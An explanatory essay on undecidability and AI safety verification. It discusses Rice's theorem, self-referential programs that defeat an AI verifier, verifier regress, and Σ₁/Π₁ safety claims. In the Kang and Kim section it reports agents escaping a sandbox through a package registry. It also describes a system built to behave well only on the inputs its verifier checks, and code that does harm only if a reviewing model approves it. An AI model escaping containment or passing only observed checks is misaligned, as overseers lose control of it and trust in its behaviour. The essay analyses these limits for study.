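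The people's advantage comes entirely from assuming that A is accurate. The definition of trust doesn't require a good reason for that assumption, and if A is inaccurate, their "proof" may reach a false conclusion. A could even write most of the proof itself, since G doesn't react to the statement "if A is accurate, G always finishes." Another AI system that assumed A was accurate could also reach the conclusion. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and whoever trusts it, rather than between machines and people, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they don't claim that human reasoning is superior. Developers could train a new version of A to give the right answer about G, but someone could then write a new G that reacts to that version.

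Asking about a different property, such as whether a program ever does something harmful, doesn't avoid the result, and setting a time limit doesn't help either. Suppose a program stops if A answers that the program will still be running after a trillion steps, and runs forever otherwise. If A is accurate, the program will still be running after a trillion steps. But A needs almost a trillion steps before it can safely answer, because an earlier answer would make the program stop before the limit, and A would be wrong.

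Answering with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A repeatedly to estimate how often A answers "halts", and runs forever if A gives that answer more than half the time. If A's probabilities must be within 25 percentage points of the truth, A has to abstain, although the program finishes at least 99% of the time. This standard applies to each program separately, so the result doesn't affect a system that only has to be right about 99% of the programs people actually give it.

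### The same puzzle for people

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem sets human minds apart from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his claim that a consistent system contains formulae it can't prove "but which we can see to be true". Panigrahy and Sharan mention the main objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

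A similar sentence can be written about a person: "The engineer will never accept this sentence." If she accepts it, it is false, so if she accepts only true sentences, she can never accept it. The sentence is then true, and her colleague can accept it. C. H. Whiteley used a sentence of this kind against Lucas in 1962. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) likewise describes its impossibility results as showing that AI systems have limits similar to those of humans.

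In practice, however, an AI model is easier to trap than the engineer, because the model is itself a program and anyone with a copy of it can write G. If G displayed its question to the engineer on a screen, she could decline to answer, watch G stop, and then tell her colleague that it finishes. To trap her completely, a program would have to predict everything she might ever say, and nobody has such a program.

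Such a case arises in ordinary work only if someone writes a program that consults the verifier about itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Panigrahy and Sharan think this "may not be implausible" once systems have general abilities. A malicious agent could, for example, submit code that runs the company's reviewing model on that same code and does harm only if the model approves it. The reviewer should refuse to approve the code. By the theorem, the rejected program would have done no harm, but the company doesn't need that program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system with this limit could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

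### Whether the verifier regress is an undecidability result

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June, applies undecidability to the verifier regress itself. He imagines an AI system that rewrites its own code, a supervisor that checks it, another supervisor that checks the first, and so on. His argument runs as follows:

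1. To audit everything a general AI system might do, a supervisor must be as expressive as the system, which means that it can run any program.
2. Each supervisor also modifies itself, in a way that would make at least some safe systems unsafe.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every system whether its safety will survive the next modification.
4. So nobody can certify that a given supervisor will keep working, and another supervisor only brings the same problem back one level higher.

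He concludes that "who verifies the verifier?" is a single undecidable question that recurs at every level, and that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

Neither conclusion follows, because step 3 is about all systems and step 4 is about one. For example, a file manager might rewrite its own search routine every night but leave all file deletion to a separate part of the program that the updates can't alter. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a single proof could cover every future version and establish that none of them deletes the last copy of a file.

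The premises about supervisors are doubtful too. A proof checker doesn't have to modify itself, and it can check proofs about programs far more complex than itself. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists proof-carrying code as a way to keep the verifier fast, but objects that it would prevent the AI system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long. This does limit the system, but it doesn't create a regress.

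Another theorem in the preprint covers verifiers that observe finitely many inputs at each stage and approve a system if it behaves correctly on all of them. For each such verifier, some changing system passes every check while always misbehaving on other inputs. The proof constructs a system that behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will observe, so whoever builds it must know those inputs in advance. A verifier can prevent this by choosing its tests at random. The theorem doesn't cover verifiers that read the code, which can prove things about inputs they never run.

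The regress would remain even if Rice's theorem were false and safety were decidable. If a company sold the engineer a program that could decide whether any system was safe, she would still need a reason to believe that the program did what the company claimed.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes two points that answer much of his argument: people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system, and whether a particular deployed system ever fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

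### Safety claims and provability claims

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, November 2026), another preprint, uses two terms from logic to explain more clearly why safety is hard to establish. A Σ₁ ("sigma-one") statement is a claim that at least one thing passes a finite check, such as "this program has an exploit" or "this theorem has a proof", so one example establishes it. A Π₁ ("pi-one") statement is a claim that everything passes, such as "no input ever makes this program misbehave". One counterexample refutes it, but successful tests establish it only if they are known to cover every case.

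Kang and Kim compare the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. They argue that in both cases a model proposed candidates and a program checked them. The attackers needed only one working exploit, just as the mathematicians needed only one valid proof. The people relying on OpenAI's sandbox needed it to have no way out, but the agents escaped through a package registry.

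Suppose a model proposes exploits for a program, a checker tests each one, and the procedure reports the program as safe if none works after a fixed number of attempts. Every exploit the checker confirms is real. But Kang and Kim prove that the procedure will wrongly report infinitely many unsafe programs as safe, however good the model is. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, someone could correct them all with a list, and the corrected procedure would decide an undecidable question.

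However, the comparison suggests too sharp a division between security and mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a Π₁ statement. A single set of four numbers could have refuted it, but mathematicians needed a proof covering every case to establish it, because no amount of calculation with particular numbers would have been enough. Kang and Kim point out that a safety claim can have such a proof too, but nobody had one for the sandbox.

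The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that no step of the program can make false, and that rules out a violation. For example, the routine that must never send the same training example to two machines keeps a list of the examples it has sent. The invariant is that every example sent is on the list and has gone to only one machine. This is true at the start because the routine has sent nothing, and it stays true because each step sends an unlisted example to one machine and adds it to the list. The proof therefore covers runs of any length without anyone having to trace them.

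A proved Π₁ claim is true as long as the axioms are consistent. If the claim were false, some input would cause a violation after a finite number of steps. A finite calculation would prove this, so the axioms would prove both the claim and its negation. Kang and Kim conclude that proofs let us rely on a single claim about the axioms, which logicians have studied for a century, instead of a new unproved claim about each program. However, for any given set of axioms, some safe programs have no proof.

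Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing. In their view, if a program has passed a million tests but has not been proved correct, we have no assurance about the next input. That standard is too strict for anyone who can tolerate a small failure rate.

### What verifiers can still do

Programmers can write programs in a form that makes them easy to check. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives the example of type systems, which restrict the structure of programs so that a compiler can decide certain properties before a program runs. These restrictions also exclude some programs that would have worked.

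*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build aligned AI systems from operations already proved aligned, and that every system be required to finish within a finite number of steps. The second requirement isn't enough, since a calculator can always finish and still add incorrectly. The proofs about the operations matter more, though safe operations don't always make a safe system. Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can certify a property for all finite hardware configurations, even if people can check each one. But a company runs its models on particular machines, so it doesn't need a certificate that covers every configuration.

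Limits on time and memory make many questions decidable in principle. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a program could check them all. But 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters, allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that verifying even simple properties of one class of transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper adds that such worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

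Statistical evidence doesn't require a decision procedure. Suppose people will use the odd calculator only with values of *a* from 0 to 999,999, and T finishes after 900,000 steps. The calculator is then wrong for 10% of these values, and the chance that 50 random tests all miss the fault is about 0.5%. If T finishes after a billion steps, neither the tests nor the users will encounter the fault. Random tests can therefore estimate how often the calculator fails in use without anyone knowing whether T ever finishes. They give much less protection when a single rare failure would be a disaster.

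For the system at hand, the question is whether anyone can find a proof or gather enough evidence, and Rice's theorem doesn't answer it. *Design, Implement and Verify* notes that programmers develop software together with an understanding of why it works. Nobody has such an understanding of a large neural network, which is a much better reason for pessimism than undecidability, but it depends on what people currently understand. Even a machine that could decide every exact question about programs couldn't help the engineer with her scoring code until someone had defined what counts as a good answer.
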